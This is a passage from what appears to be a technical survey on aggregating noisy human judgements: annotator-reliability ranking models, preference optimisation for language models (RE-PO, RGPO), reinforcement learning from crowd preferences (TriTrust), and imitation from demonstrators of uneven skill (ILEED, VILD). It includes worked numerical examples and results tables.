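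P(*i* over *j*) = *F*(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ + θₛ(*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ)),

where *m* is 1 for men and 0 for women. A θₛ of 0.5 means that this annotator picks the man as older 62% of the time when the two are really the same age. Comparisons between two men or two women are unaffected, because the terms cancel.

This model has its own ambiguity, because adding 0.5 to every man's reward and subtracting 0.5 from every annotator's θₛ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The comparisons therefore show how annotators' biases differ, but not how much bias they all share. Shuffling the sides corrects for a shared position bias, but not for this one. To measure it, the organizer needs some items whose true order is known.

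### Fitting the rationality model step by step

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the rationality model with a form of EM. Because the model uses a logistic function, no formula gives the best rewards directly. They therefore attach a hidden number, a Pólya-Gamma variable, to each comparison purely to simplify the calculation. Once this variable has a value, the logarithm of the choice's probability becomes a parabola, whose peak is easy to find.

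All rewards start at 0 and all rationalities at 0.8. For each comparison, let *d* be the reward of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one, and let *x* = β*d*. The E step computes the expected value of the hidden number,

κ = tanh(*x*/2) / (2*x*),

or ¼ if *x* is 0. With κ fixed, each choice acts like a measurement which says that *x* should equal 1/(2κ), and κ is the weight of that measurement. If *x* is 5, the measurement says 5.07, so a choice that the model already expected changes little. If *x* is −2, because the annotator picked the item with the lower estimated reward, the measurement says +2.6 and pulls hard against the current estimates.

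The M step then fits these measurements in two alternating parts. With the rewards held fixed, each annotator's new rationality is

β = ½∑*d* / (∑κ*d*² + 1),

with both sums running over that annotator's choices. The 1 in the denominator comes from a prior that pulls the estimate toward zero. Suppose an annotator has made three choices with differences of 2, 1 and −1, so the last one went against the current ranking. At β = 0.8 the values of κ are 0.208, 0.237 and 0.237. The top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is 2.305, which gives a new β of 0.43. Without the prior it would be 0.77. With 300 choices in the same proportions it would be 0.76 even with the prior.

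With the rationalities held fixed, each comparison gives a target reward for each of its two items. The winner's target is the loser's reward plus 1/(2κβ), and the loser's target is the winner's reward minus the same amount. An item's new reward is the average of its targets, each weighted by β²κ. Since every target depends on another item's reward, the method finds all the rewards together by solving a set of linear equations. Comparisons from a spammer with β = 0 get no weight. If a judge's β is negative, the term 1/(2κβ) changes sign, so a "win" lowers the item's reward.

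After each round, the program recenters the rewards, rescales them to a standard size and adjusts the rationalities to match. It stops when the average log-likelihood rises by less than a millionth. The first round must update the rewards before the rationalities, although the paper lists the rationalities first. While all rewards are 0, every *d* is 0, so updating the rationalities would set them all to 0, and neither they nor the rewards would change after that.

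Shejole and colleagues prove that, given enough data, each M step comes close to the best possible solution for that step. The theorem assumes rewards in a narrow range, between −0.1 and 0.1, where even an annotator with a rationality of 1 picks the better item at most 55% of the time. The required number of comparisons also grows with the number of annotators times the number of items. For the larger of their two real datasets, that product is 37 million, about 150 times the number of comparisons available, so the practical reason to use the method is its speed.

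A simpler EM works for annotators who sometimes guess. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that an annotator follows Bradley-Terry with probability *q* and otherwise tosses a coin. The hidden variable is whether each answer was a guess. If *q* is 0.8 and Bradley-Terry gives the chosen item a 90% chance, the probability that the answer was not a guess is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.10), or 88%. If the chosen item had only a 10% chance, that probability falls to 44%. The M step averages these probabilities to update *q* and uses them as weights to update the rewards. This model, called BBQ, is algebraically equivalent to Crowd-BT with *t* = (1 + *q*)/2. Because *t* cannot fall below a half, BBQ can ignore an adversarial annotator's answers but cannot learn from them by reversing them.

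### Results on faces and reading difficulty

Shejole and colleagues compared these models on two public datasets. In the first, from *IMDB-WIKI-SbS* (2021), 4,091 annotators made 250,249 choices about which of two people looked older, from 9,150 photographs of people whose ages are known. The second contains 11,763 choices by 624 annotators about which of two passages was harder to read, with official reading levels as the answer key. The table shows the percentage of item pairs that each method put in the right order:

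| Method | What it adds | Faces | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | nothing | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| BARP | bias toward a group | 79.08% | 68.19% |
| FactorBT | bias toward a side | 79.16% | 69.47% |
| Crowd-BT | reversed answers | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Rationality model, gradient descent | rationality | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| Rationality model, EM | rationality | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On the face dataset, the best reliability model gained 0.2 percentage points. There was little left to gain, because the organizers had already removed annotators who failed gold questions about pairs with a large age gap. Everybody probably shares many of the remaining mistakes, since some people look older than they are. EM and gradient descent fitted the same model about equally well, but EM took 7 seconds, compared with 83 for gradient descent and 138 for Crowd-BT.

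The gain on the reading passages was ten times as large, at two points for Crowd-BT. Chen and colleagues, who collected these comparisons, had found a similar gain in 2013, from 68.2% to 69.8%, with each model at its best λ. When they fitted Bradley-Terry to the majority winner of each pair, it did worse than the plain model, at 67.0%, because a three-to-two vote then counts the same as a unanimous one.

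Researchers have not settled which reliability model is best. On the reading passages, three teams each found that their own model did best: Crowd-BT for Chen and colleagues, the rationality model for Jin and colleagues, and FactorBT for Bugakova and colleagues. Shejole and colleagues, however, found that Crowd-BT beat their method on the same passages. The margins can be tiny. Jin and colleagues also had 199 people compare the populations of 15 countries, two at a time. They report a Kendall's tau of 0.790 for the rationality model, 0.771 for Crowd-BT and 0.752 for plain Bradley-Terry, which means the models put 94, 93 and 92 of the 105 pairs of countries in the right order.

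### When spammers join the crowd

To see what happens without screening, Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to both datasets, up to 44.4% of all annotators. In one version the spammers chose at random, in another they always chose the same side, and in a third they deliberately gave the wrong answer. A fourth version mixed the three types equally. On the face dataset, the rationality models held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, while plain Bradley-Terry and BARP lost much of their accuracy.

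A rough calculation explains the difference. At 44.4%, there are four spammers for every five original annotators. If the four choose at random, the preference in the data keeps its direction but only 5/9 of its former strength, so the plain model needs about three times as many comparisons to estimate it as precisely. If the four always give the wrong answer, they cancel four of the five honest votes, which leaves 1/9 of the strength, and the plain model needs about 81 times as many comparisons. A model that identifies the four as adversarial can flip their answers and lose no information. The experiment kept spammers below half of the annotators. With an adversarial majority, the reliability models would have returned the reversed ranking.

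Aczel and colleagues collected comparisons of compressed images from 50 screened and 62 unscreened real annotators. They then resampled the data many times and recorded how often each method picked the same best item as it had on the full data. With screened annotators, all three methods did so at least 98% of the time. With all annotators included, BBQ did so 99% of the time, Crowd-BT 85% and plain Bradley-Terry 75%. The rest of the ranking hardly differed between methods. Stability alone doesn't prove that a method is right, but on the unscreened annotators' comparisons, only BBQ correctly ranked the reference image first. Since BBQ is a restricted form of Crowd-BT, its advantage must come from the restriction, the priors or the fitting procedure.

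### When each annotator gives few answers

Aczel and colleagues suggest that Crowd-BT performed poorly because each person had made fewer than 40 comparisons. But the number needed isn't fixed, since Crowd-BT still gained two points with the reading annotators, who averaged only 19 each.

Shejole and colleagues simulated 100 items and 500 annotators, varying the number of answers per annotator from 4 to 200. With rationalities between 0 and 1, so that nobody was adversarial, plain Bradley-Terry ranked the items better than the reliability models when answers were scarce, because estimating 500 rationalities from four answers each adds more noise than it removes. With more answers, the reliability models ranked them better than Bradley-Terry. Among the reliability models, the rationality model did better than Crowd-BT up to about 20 answers per annotator.

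When rationalities ranged from −1 to 1, the reliability models were far ahead at every size. But in this setting, judges who tend to pick the better item and judges who tend to pick the worse one balance on average, so about half of the simulated crowds should favor the worse items overall and produce a reversed ranking. The high scores presumably depend on someone having flipped the reversed rankings. An organizer can identify them with a few gold pairs, but not from the comparisons alone.

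## Training reward models and language models on many people's preferences

The ranking methods give every item its own reward, which works for a fixed set of photographs or reading passages. But a chatbot rarely writes the same answer twice, so most answers appear in one comparison or none. Developers therefore train a neural network, called a reward model, to calculate a reward from an answer's text, even if nobody has judged that answer.

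### From a list of rewards to a network

Liu and colleagues describe the usual construction. Developers take a trained language model, remove its final layer, which predicts the next word, and add one that outputs a single number:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *v* · φ(*x*, *y*).

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, φ(*x*, *y*) is the list of numbers the network uses to represent the two together, and *v* is a list of weights. In one version of the Llama language model, φ has 4,096 numbers. Training adjusts *v* and the rest of the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model.

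A reward model scores all answers with the same weights, so training it on a choice between two answers about tax also changes the rewards it gives to other answers about tax. This makes it possible to compare annotators who never judged the same pair, as with a classifier, but it also spreads the effects of their mistakes to other answers. According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, reward models often favor length or agreement with the user over factual correctness, and unreliable human feedback is a major reason.

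Such errors do more damage here than in a ranking because the reward is used to train the language model. In the next stage, the language model writes answers, and reinforcement learning makes those with high rewards more likely. If the reward model favors length, the language model learns to pad its answers. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a setting τ times a measure of how far the language model's answer probabilities have moved from their starting values.

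Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, does not need a separate reward model. It defines the reward of an answer as τ log(π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)), where π₀ is the answer's probability before training and π is its current probability. Training fits the Bradley-Terry model directly to the choices. Suppose τ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The rewards then differ by 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, which gives the recorded choice a probability of 53%. In their standard forms, DPO and reward-model training give every choice the same weight, regardless of who made it.

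### RE-PO: reliability inside the training loop

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, add annotator reliability to DPO. As in Crowd-BT, each annotator reports the right preference with probability *t* and the opposite otherwise. Let *p* be the probability that the current language model gives to a recorded choice. The E step computes the probability that the choice is correct:

*q* = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)).

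If *p* is 0.2, the choice is correct with probability 0.27 if the annotator's reliability is 0.6, and 0.69 if it is 0.9. The M step trains the language model on the choice with weight *q* and on the reverse choice with weight 1 − *q*, and sets each annotator's reliability to the average *q* of their choices. In practice, Cao and colleagues start every annotator's reliability at 0.9 and, after each small batch, move it a tenth of the way toward the annotator's average *q* for that batch.

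With the DPO loss, a choice pulls on the model in proportion to *q* − *p*. Ordinary DPO sets *q* to 1, so a choice with *p* = 0.2 pulls with strength 0.8. Under RE-PO the strength is 0.49 for the annotator of reliability 0.9, 0.07 for the one of reliability 0.6 and zero for a spammer. By Cao and colleagues' formula, the pull reverses direction only for annotators whose reliability is below one half, although they describe training as reversing when *q* is close to zero. For annotators whose reliability is above one half, *q* is always larger than *p*, so a suspicious choice still pulls the model the way the annotator chose, but weakly.

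The main tests used two language models and four training losses (DPO and the related IPO, SimPO and CPO). On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, another language model, the judge, compares the trained model's answers with reference answers. The table shows win rates in percent, adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers. Label smoothing, the simple alternative, assigns the same fixed uncertainty to every choice.

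| Loss | Mistral-7B, standard | Mistral-7B, smoothing | Mistral-7B, RE-PO | Llama-3-8B, standard | Llama-3-8B, smoothing | Llama-3-8B, RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO beat the standard loss in all eight cases and label smoothing in six. These results don't show whether it can tell annotators apart, because the training data, built on a collection of prompts called UltraFeedback, does not record who made each choice. Cao and colleagues therefore treated all the choices as coming from one virtual annotator. With a single *t* for everybody, *q* depends only on how plausible the choice already is under the language model.

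MultiPref does identify its 227 annotators, so RE-PO can estimate a separate reliability for each. Compared with ordinary DPO, RE-PO raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B from 36.7% to 41.1%, and that of Mistral-7B from 28.8% to 31.8%. The gains were about the same with a different language model as judge. The comparison does not include RE-PO with one shared reliability, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from distinguishing the annotators. Across the two datasets, the gains were not consistently larger with separate reliabilities. For DPO on Mistral-7B, the gain was 3.0 points on MultiPref and 7.0 points with the virtual annotator.

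The seven-point gain also depends on the settings. Starting the reliability at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 instead of 0.9 cut the win rate from 35.5% to about 31%, still above ordinary DPO's 28.5%. Updating the reliability much more slowly cut the win rate without the length adjustment to about 27% or 28%, slightly below that of ordinary DPO.

### The circularity of the estimates

RE-PO estimates each annotator's reliability by comparing their answers with the predictions of the model it is training on those answers. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliability converges to the true one if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences and are not all one half. The proof therefore assumes a model so accurate that an organizer who had it would hardly need the annotators.

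Suppose instead that the model favors long answers, and that on some questions it gives the shorter answer a probability of only 0.2. One annotator checks the facts and picks the shorter, correct answer every time. If the model doesn't change, each update reduces this annotator's odds of being reliable by a factor of four. The estimated reliability falls from 0.9 to 0.69, 0.36, 0.12 and then 0.03. After the second update it is below one half, and RE-PO begins to train the model to prefer the answers the annotator rejected. Real annotators also judge pairs on which they agree with the model, which slows or prevents the collapse, but the method still tends to reinforce whatever the model already favors.

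A large network can cause the reverse problem by memorizing individual training examples. If it comes to give every recorded choice a probability of 0.95, even a spammer's, then *q* approaches 1 for all of them and every annotator looks reliable.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method might fail if the language model started out badly misaligned. They report no sign of this in their experiments, which began with models already trained to follow instructions. In a separate test, they reversed some choices in copies of a dataset, and the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones, as defined by GPT-4o's judgments. Because the added errors were random, this test doesn't cover a bias that the model and most annotators share.

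On MultiPref, most of the estimated reliabilities were close to 1, but some were much lower, whatever the starting value. The low estimates belong to people who often disagreed with the model. Some of them may be careless and others may be the careful fact-checkers of the example, and only outside evidence, such as gold questions, could tell them apart. The benchmark has a similar weakness, because its judge is a language model that may share the leanings of the model under test. Zhang and colleagues found in their study of diverging preferences that such judges, like standard reward models, fail to account for disagreement between annotators.

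### RGPO: combining the votes first

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) proposes Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which estimates reliability before training the language model, so the model's biases cannot affect the estimates. But RGPO needs several annotators per pair, whereas RE-PO can use pairs that only one person judged.

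RGPO applies the Dawid-Skene model with three classes: answer A is better, answer B is better, or they tie. It removes the pairs it classifies as ties and trains on the rest. An annotator's reliability score is the average of the diagonal entries of their confusion matrix.

A weight for each remaining pair then reflects how far the annotators agreed. Among those who named a winner, let *P* be the share of the total reliability behind A. The agreement is

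*s* = 1 + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂(1 − *P*),

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The pair's weight in the training loss is ½(tanh(*s*/λ) + 1), where λ controls how sharply the weight rises. Suppose three annotators with scores of 0.7 choose A and one with a score of 0.5 chooses B. Then *P* is 0.81, *s* is 0.29 and, with λ = 1, the weight is 0.64. A unanimous pair gets 0.88 and an evenly split one gets 0.5, so even a complete lack of agreement reduces a pair's influence by less than half.

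Huang and colleagues tested RGPO with three training losses, two language models and two datasets. They scored the models on AlpacaEval 2, with and without the length adjustment, and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. For Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-adjusted score from 35.6% to 38.3% and the Arena-Hard score from 43.7% to 46.6%. Overall, RGPO raised 32 of the 36 scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin. The other four scores, all for Qwen2.5-7B, fell by at most 1.1 points, including a drop from 78.2% to 77.1% on Arena-Hard after DPO on MultiPref.

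An ablation, in which the researchers removed one part of the method at a time, shows where the gains with Llama-3-8B came from:

| Training on MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on equal-weight votes | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Agreement weights only | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid-Skene labels only | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

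The agreement weights hardly helped by themselves but added about a point when combined with the Dawid-Skene labels, which provided most of the benefit. One difference between these labels and equal-weight votes is how many pairs count as ties. On MultiPref, the share of ties was 12.27% with equal-weight votes and 29.03% with Dawid-Skene labels, which left 7,424 pairs for training instead of 9,177.

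Dawid-Skene can label a pair a tie even when one answer wins the vote. Suppose that when A is better, annotators answer "A" 75% of the time, "tie" 15% and "B" 10%. When the answers are equally good, they say "A" 40% of the time, "tie" 20% and "B" 40%. Two votes for A, one for B and one for a tie have a probability of 0.75² × 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.0084 if A is better and 0.4² × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0128 if the answers are equally good. An equal-weight vote picks A, but Dawid-Skene picks the tie if the classes are equally common. Its tie class therefore includes disputed pairs as well as those that annotators found equal.

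The gain could come from dropping disputed pairs rather than from knowing which annotators to trust. Huang and colleagues partly tested this by dropping the pairs that the annotators themselves were least confident about. This raised the Arena-Hard score to 45.2%, an increase about half as large as RGPO's, but raised the length-adjusted score to only 36.1%. A more direct test would drop the same number of pairs with split votes, regardless of who cast them.

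Reliability estimates for the same people can also mean different things. RGPO's scores on MultiPref averaged 0.65, while RE-PO put most annotators near 1. RGPO lowers an annotator's score for naming a winner when the inferred label is a tie. RE-PO can instead attribute disagreement to the two answers being close in quality, without lowering anyone's reliability. RGPO's scores below 0.4 mostly belonged to people with very few labels, a problem that smoothing or a prior would reduce.

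### HelpSteer2 and the missing identities

The second dataset was a version of HelpSteer2 with 11,824 pairs. It includes the separate ratings behind each combined score but doesn't identify the raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings, up to the sixth, as one annotator. For example, all the ratings listed first counted as one person's.

The positions' reliability scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, and some positions had consistently higher ratings or larger gaps between the two answers. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the positions capture real differences in annotation behavior, but the way the list was put together could produce the same pattern. For instance, if the organizers had asked for extra ratings only when the early ones disagreed, the later positions would contain more disputed pairs and look less reliable, even if all the annotators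 were equally good.

RGPO's largest gains on HelpSteer2 were with SimPO, where it raised Llama-3-8B's AlpacaEval 2 score without length adjustment from 12.3% to 25.6%. The model had scored 31.6% before any preference training, so RGPO recovered only part of the drop. With length adjustment, however, its score was ten points higher than before preference training. These gains show that RGPO can help when training is unstable, but they don't measure the value of knowing who the individual annotators are, because the data doesn't identify them.

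### TriTrust: trusting, ignoring or inverting a source

Preference learning is also common in control tasks, such as teaching a simulated robot to walk. Annotators compare short clips of the robot's behavior, a network learns a reward from their choices, and the robot's policy learns to increase that reward. The next clips come from the new policy, so a mistake in the reward affects which behavior annotators see later.

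*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) adapts the rationality model to this setting in a method called TriTrust. It replaces each item's separate reward with the network's total reward for a clip, and again gives each annotator a rationality β. TriTrust accepts the answers of annotators with a positive β, ignores the answers of those with a β near zero, and inverts the answers of those with a negative β.

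Training updates the reward network and every annotator's β together in small steps. Suppose the network gives clip *i* a reward 2 units higher than clip *j*, and an annotator's β is 0.5, which predicts a 73% chance of choosing *i*. Choosing *i* raises β by an amount proportional to 0.27 × 2 = 0.54, and choosing *j* lowers it in proportion to 0.73 × 2 = 1.46. If the annotator chooses at random, the average change is therefore proportional to −0.46, and β drifts toward zero. If the annotator always picks the worse clip, β falls faster and continues below zero.

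These updates only make sense if the network's ranking is roughly right. As with any ranking from comparisons, reversing all the rewards and all the βs fits the data equally well, but the reversed rewards would train the robot to do the opposite of what people want. To avoid this, TriTrust starts by trusting all annotators equally and setting the final layer of the reward network to zero, so all clips begin with the same reward. The first update then works like an ordinary vote, and if reliable annotators outnumber adversarial ones, the reward starts moving in the right direction.

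Two further steps keep training stable. After each update, the program passes the βs through a function that limits extreme values, then divides them by the largest absolute value, so the most strongly trusted or distrusted annotator always has a β of 1 or −1. It also multiplies each annotator's influence on the reward by the size of their β relative to the average, so an annotator whose β has fallen halfway to zero loses more than half of their influence.

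In a test without a robot, Hosseini and colleagues simulated four annotators and checked whether the learned reward's correlation with the true reward was above 0.5. Each percentage comes from 200 runs.

| Simulated annotators | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

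The last column makes an ordinary start look riskier than it is. Whenever reliable annotators were in the majority, at least 92% of runs succeeded with random starting rewards about as large as a standard network would produce. In a larger test with ten annotators and every possible mixture of the three types, runs that started from zero succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones. The number of random annotators mattered little, so reliable ones did not need to be more than half of the crowd. With equal numbers of reliable and adversarial annotators, the result was close to chance, and with more adversarial than reliable ones, the learned reward was reversed.

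Hosseini and colleagues then trained complete policies with four simulated annotators, three reliable and one adversarial. Each annotator judged different clips, so they could not vote on the same pair. On a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a target, TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a policy trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, the standard method on which TriTrust builds, stayed near zero. RIME, which looks for individual bad comparisons but not for bad annotators, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust. On a running task, TriTrust scored about 800, and RIME, the best alternative, scored 570. When the fourth annotator answered at random instead of adversarially, the differences were much smaller.

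A consistent adversary can be much more useful than a spammer, who answers at random. On a walking task with two reliable and two random annotators, training on 500 comparisons gave a score of 533 when the fifth annotator was adversarial and 263 when the fifth was also random. The advantage shrank with more data and had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

On the same task, with one adversary among the five annotators, the full method reached about 950. Without the extra weighting by the size of β, it leveled off at about 550 because the two random annotators kept influencing the reward. When Crowd-BT's probability of a reversed answer replaced β, the method reached about 850 but fell to about 700 late in training. The comparison may have favored TriTrust, because the simulated annotators were defined by a rationality parameter, as TriTrust assumes.

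### Using several answers to the same comparison

TriTrust can learn from comparisons that only one person has judged. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) instead has every annotator judge every pair of clips. It weights the annotators with a spectral method and trains the reward network on the combined labels.

In simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 people, most with error rates between 15% and 40%, this method gave more accurate labels than majority vote in about 90% of crowds. The improvement was usually below four percentage points and largest when the annotators differed most in accuracy. Chhan and colleagues argue that these small gains accumulate, because better labels early on produce a better policy and more useful clips later. Their policies improved clearly with a crowd selected because the method's labels were about four points more accurate than majority vote's,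 and only slightly with a crowd in which the two sets of labels were about equally accurate.

They also simulated a crowd in which eleven people wanted a hopping robot to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the eleven had positive weights and the four had negative ones, so the method could tell the groups apart. Once the robot had learned to do both, the groups agreed about which clips were better, so their weights no longer differed. TriTrust would presumably have treated such a minority as adversarial and inverted its answers, and Hosseini and colleagues warn against using it where people legitimately want different things.

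*Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds* (Zhang and Kashima, 2021) introduces Deep Crowd-BT, which falls between these two approaches. Like Crowd-BT, it assumes that an answer may be reversed, but it estimates a separate reliability for each answer instead of one for each annotator. A second network calculates this reliability from three inputs: who gave the answer, what others said about the same pair and who they were, and how strongly the current reward favors one of the clips. The last input lets the network treat a "tie" as less reliable when one clip's estimated reward is much higher.

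Zhang and Kashima tested the method on recordings of four Atari video games with 2,500 simulated annotators, who were right 70% of the time on average and judged at most 20 pairs each. Compared with plain Bradley-Terry and majority vote, the method led to better play in two of the games and faster learning in all four. The experiment shows that the other answers are useful when each person supplies few. It does not test whether reliability should depend on the pair, because each simulated annotator was equally accurate on every pair. The added flexibility also makes the method circular in the same way as RE-PO, since the second network can learn to rate an answer as unreliable because it contradicts the current reward.

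### Expertise that depends on the situation

*The Expertise Problem*, by Daniels-Koch and Freedman, applies the idea that reliability depends on both the person and the part of the task to preference learning. Their experiments specified each teacher's expertise in advance. In 2025, Czempin, Freedman and colleagues learned both expertise and a reward network from the answers. According to Hosseini and colleagues, this method replaces each annotator's fixed β with a function β(*x*) of the situation. For example, an annotator might have a β of 1 for medical questions and 0.2 for legal ones. If two answers differ in reward by 2, that person picks the better one 88% of the time on medical questions and 60% of the time on legal ones.

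Unlike TriTrust, this method assumes that nobody is adversarial, so β is never negative and the reward cannot be reversed. It also uses a fixed dataset, so it does not interact with a changing policy. Czempin and colleagues used a small set of trusted answers to choose which version of the trained network to keep, which gives some protection against a model that merely agrees with its annotators.

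Letting β vary makes the scale of the reward harder to determine. If everyone's β for legal questions doubles and all the differences in reward between legal answers halve, the predicted choices and the ranking of the answers stay the same. The smaller differences still affect the later training of a language model. Reinforcement learning balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model, so halving the legal rewards has the same effect as doubling that penalty for legal questions, and the model would improve less on them.

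## Learning from demonstrations of uneven skill

An organizer cannot simply put demonstrations to a vote. Several people can label the same photograph or compare the same two answers, but they rarely demonstrate what to do in the same situation. Two people parking a car hardly ever pass through the same position at the same speed, so there is seldom a second demonstration to compare with any particular turn of the wheel. Even when they do face the same situation, different actions may both be right. If one driver passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the average of the two steers into it. A wrong label on one photograph also does not change the next photograph, whereas a driver who turns too late faces a different situation from then on, so an early mistake affects the rest of the demonstration.

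### Copying the average demonstrator

Imitation learning trains a policy from demonstrations, without access to the reward. Its simplest form, behavior cloning, treats each recording as a list of situations *s* and actions *a*. It makes the recorded actions as probable as possible by minimizing

−∑ log π(*a*|*s*),

where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in situation *s*. With enough data, the policy reproduces the mixture of what the demonstrators did in each situation. As Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues point out in *VILD* (2019), it therefore averages over experts and amateurs alike.

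Suppose there are two possible actions. One demonstrator knows the best action with probability 0.9, another with probability 0.2, and both pick at random when they don't know. They choose the best action 95% and 60% of the time. If they supply equal amounts of data, a policy that copies both chooses the best action 77.5% of the time. In a task with ten such decisions in a row, the skilled demonstrator makes every choice correctly 60% of the time, while the policy does so only 8% of the time.

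Always taking the most common action would solve this example, but it requires many recordings of the same situation, and it fails where most people make the same mistake. The policy's own mistakes also lead it into situations nobody recorded, where it has nothing to copy and is likely to make more mistakes. Researchers call this compounding error.

### ILEED: estimating skill along with the policy

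Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, turn the two-action example into a method called ILEED. They assume that demonstrator *i* follows a shared policy π with probability ρᵢ(*s*) and otherwise picks one of the *K* possible actions at random:

πᵢ(*a*|*s*) = ρᵢ(*s*) π(*a*|*s*) + (1 − ρᵢ(*s*))/*K*.

Training adjusts the shared policy and everyone's skill together to maximize the log-likelihood of the recorded actions,

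∑ᵢ ∑ log[ρᵢ(*s*) π(*a*|*s*) + (1 − ρᵢ(*s*))/*K*],

where the inner sum covers everything demonstrator *i* recorded. If every ρ is 1, this is behavior cloning. For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, low skill instead widens the spread of the shared policy's actions.

Skill can vary with the situation. A network gives each situation a weight for each of several hidden skills, according to how much the situation requires that skill. Each demonstrator has a rating for each skill. The model multiplies each rating by the matching weight, adds up the products and uses the logistic function to convert the sum into a probability, ρ. Someone with ratings of 2 and −1 has a ρ of 0.88 where only the first skill matters (weights 1 and 0) and 0.27 where only the second does (weights 0 and 1).

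ILEED needs no skill labels because its model treats skilled people as more predictable. If many demonstrators act alike in similar situations, the shared policy learns that behavior, and those who follow it get a higher ρ. Their other actions then influence the policy more. Each action counts in proportion to the probability that it was not a random choice, as in BBQ, the ranking model for annotators who sometimes guess. If there are two possible actions and the current policy gave the chosen one a probability of 0.1, the probability that the choice was not random is 64% for someone with a ρ of 0.9 and 5% for someone with a ρ of 0.2.

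However, as with a classifier trained on every annotator's labels, the data may not determine the skills or the policy. In the two-action example, skills of 1 and 0.22 fit as well as the true ones if the shared policy picks the best action only 95% of the time. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the best fit gives the right policy if the model is told in advance which skills each situation requires and those requirements overlap enough. The overlap helps because a wrong estimate in one situation then leads to wrong predictions in others. In practice, the model has to learn the requirements from the same recordings.

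### How ILEED performed

ILEED did better than the alternatives in 21 of 23 settings and improved the final reward by 7% on average. In one simulation, a program had to cross a grid without hitting obstacles, and nine of its ten demonstrators acted at random 99% of the time. Behavior cloning scored 0.18 and ILEED 0.91, out of a maximum of 1. But when all ten demonstrators were skilled, behavior cloning scored 0.63 and ILEED 0.94, so some of ILEED's advantage came from discounting stray random actions rather than from distinguishing skilled demonstrators from unskilled ones.

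The main test with human data used Robomimic, a public collection of robot demonstrations. Six people steered a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod, 50 times each. Two of them are rated "better" in the dataset, two "okay" and two "worse". The table gives success rates for ILEED and for the strongest standard imitation method, behavior cloning with a network that retains information from earlier steps.

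| Demonstrators | Standard imitation | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Two worse | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Two okay | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Two better | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Worse and okay | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Worse and better | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Okay and better | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% |

The gain was about seven or eight points with two demonstrators of the same grade, three or four points with two grades mixed, and zero with all six people. If the gain came from sorting skilled people from unskilled ones, one would expect the opposite pattern. People with the same grade may still differ in skill, and each figure averages only three runs, but the results are weak evidence that estimating skill caused the gain.

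ILEED also estimated skill from chess endgames, with players divided into five groups by rating. Its estimates rose with rating, from 0.921 to 0.933, although the top two groups were almost tied.

In all these tests each demonstrator had a single skill level, because letting skill vary by situation did not improve the results. Beliaev and colleagues used varying skill only in a final simulation, which had three tasks in succession. Each of the three demonstrators was an expert at one task and acted at random 99% of the time in the other two. ILEED scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator, because it could learn each task from the demonstrator who was expert at it. When all three demonstrators were experts at every task, ILEED scored 0.89 and the demonstrators scored 0.94.

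### Inferring the reward and the skill together

ILEED learns only from recordings, so compounding error remains a problem. Tangkaratt and colleagues' method, VILD, instead infers a reward from the demonstrations and then trains the policy by trial and error in the environment. The policy can learn to recover from situations that nobody demonstrated, but the organizer needs a simulator or a robot that can safely make mistakes.

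VILD assumes that every demonstrator intends to do what an expert would do, but that the action they carry out includes random noise. It estimates each person's noise level along with the reward. The noisier the person, the less VILD relies on the recorded action and the more it relies on the reward to infer the intended one. It also trains more often on recordings from people with little noise.

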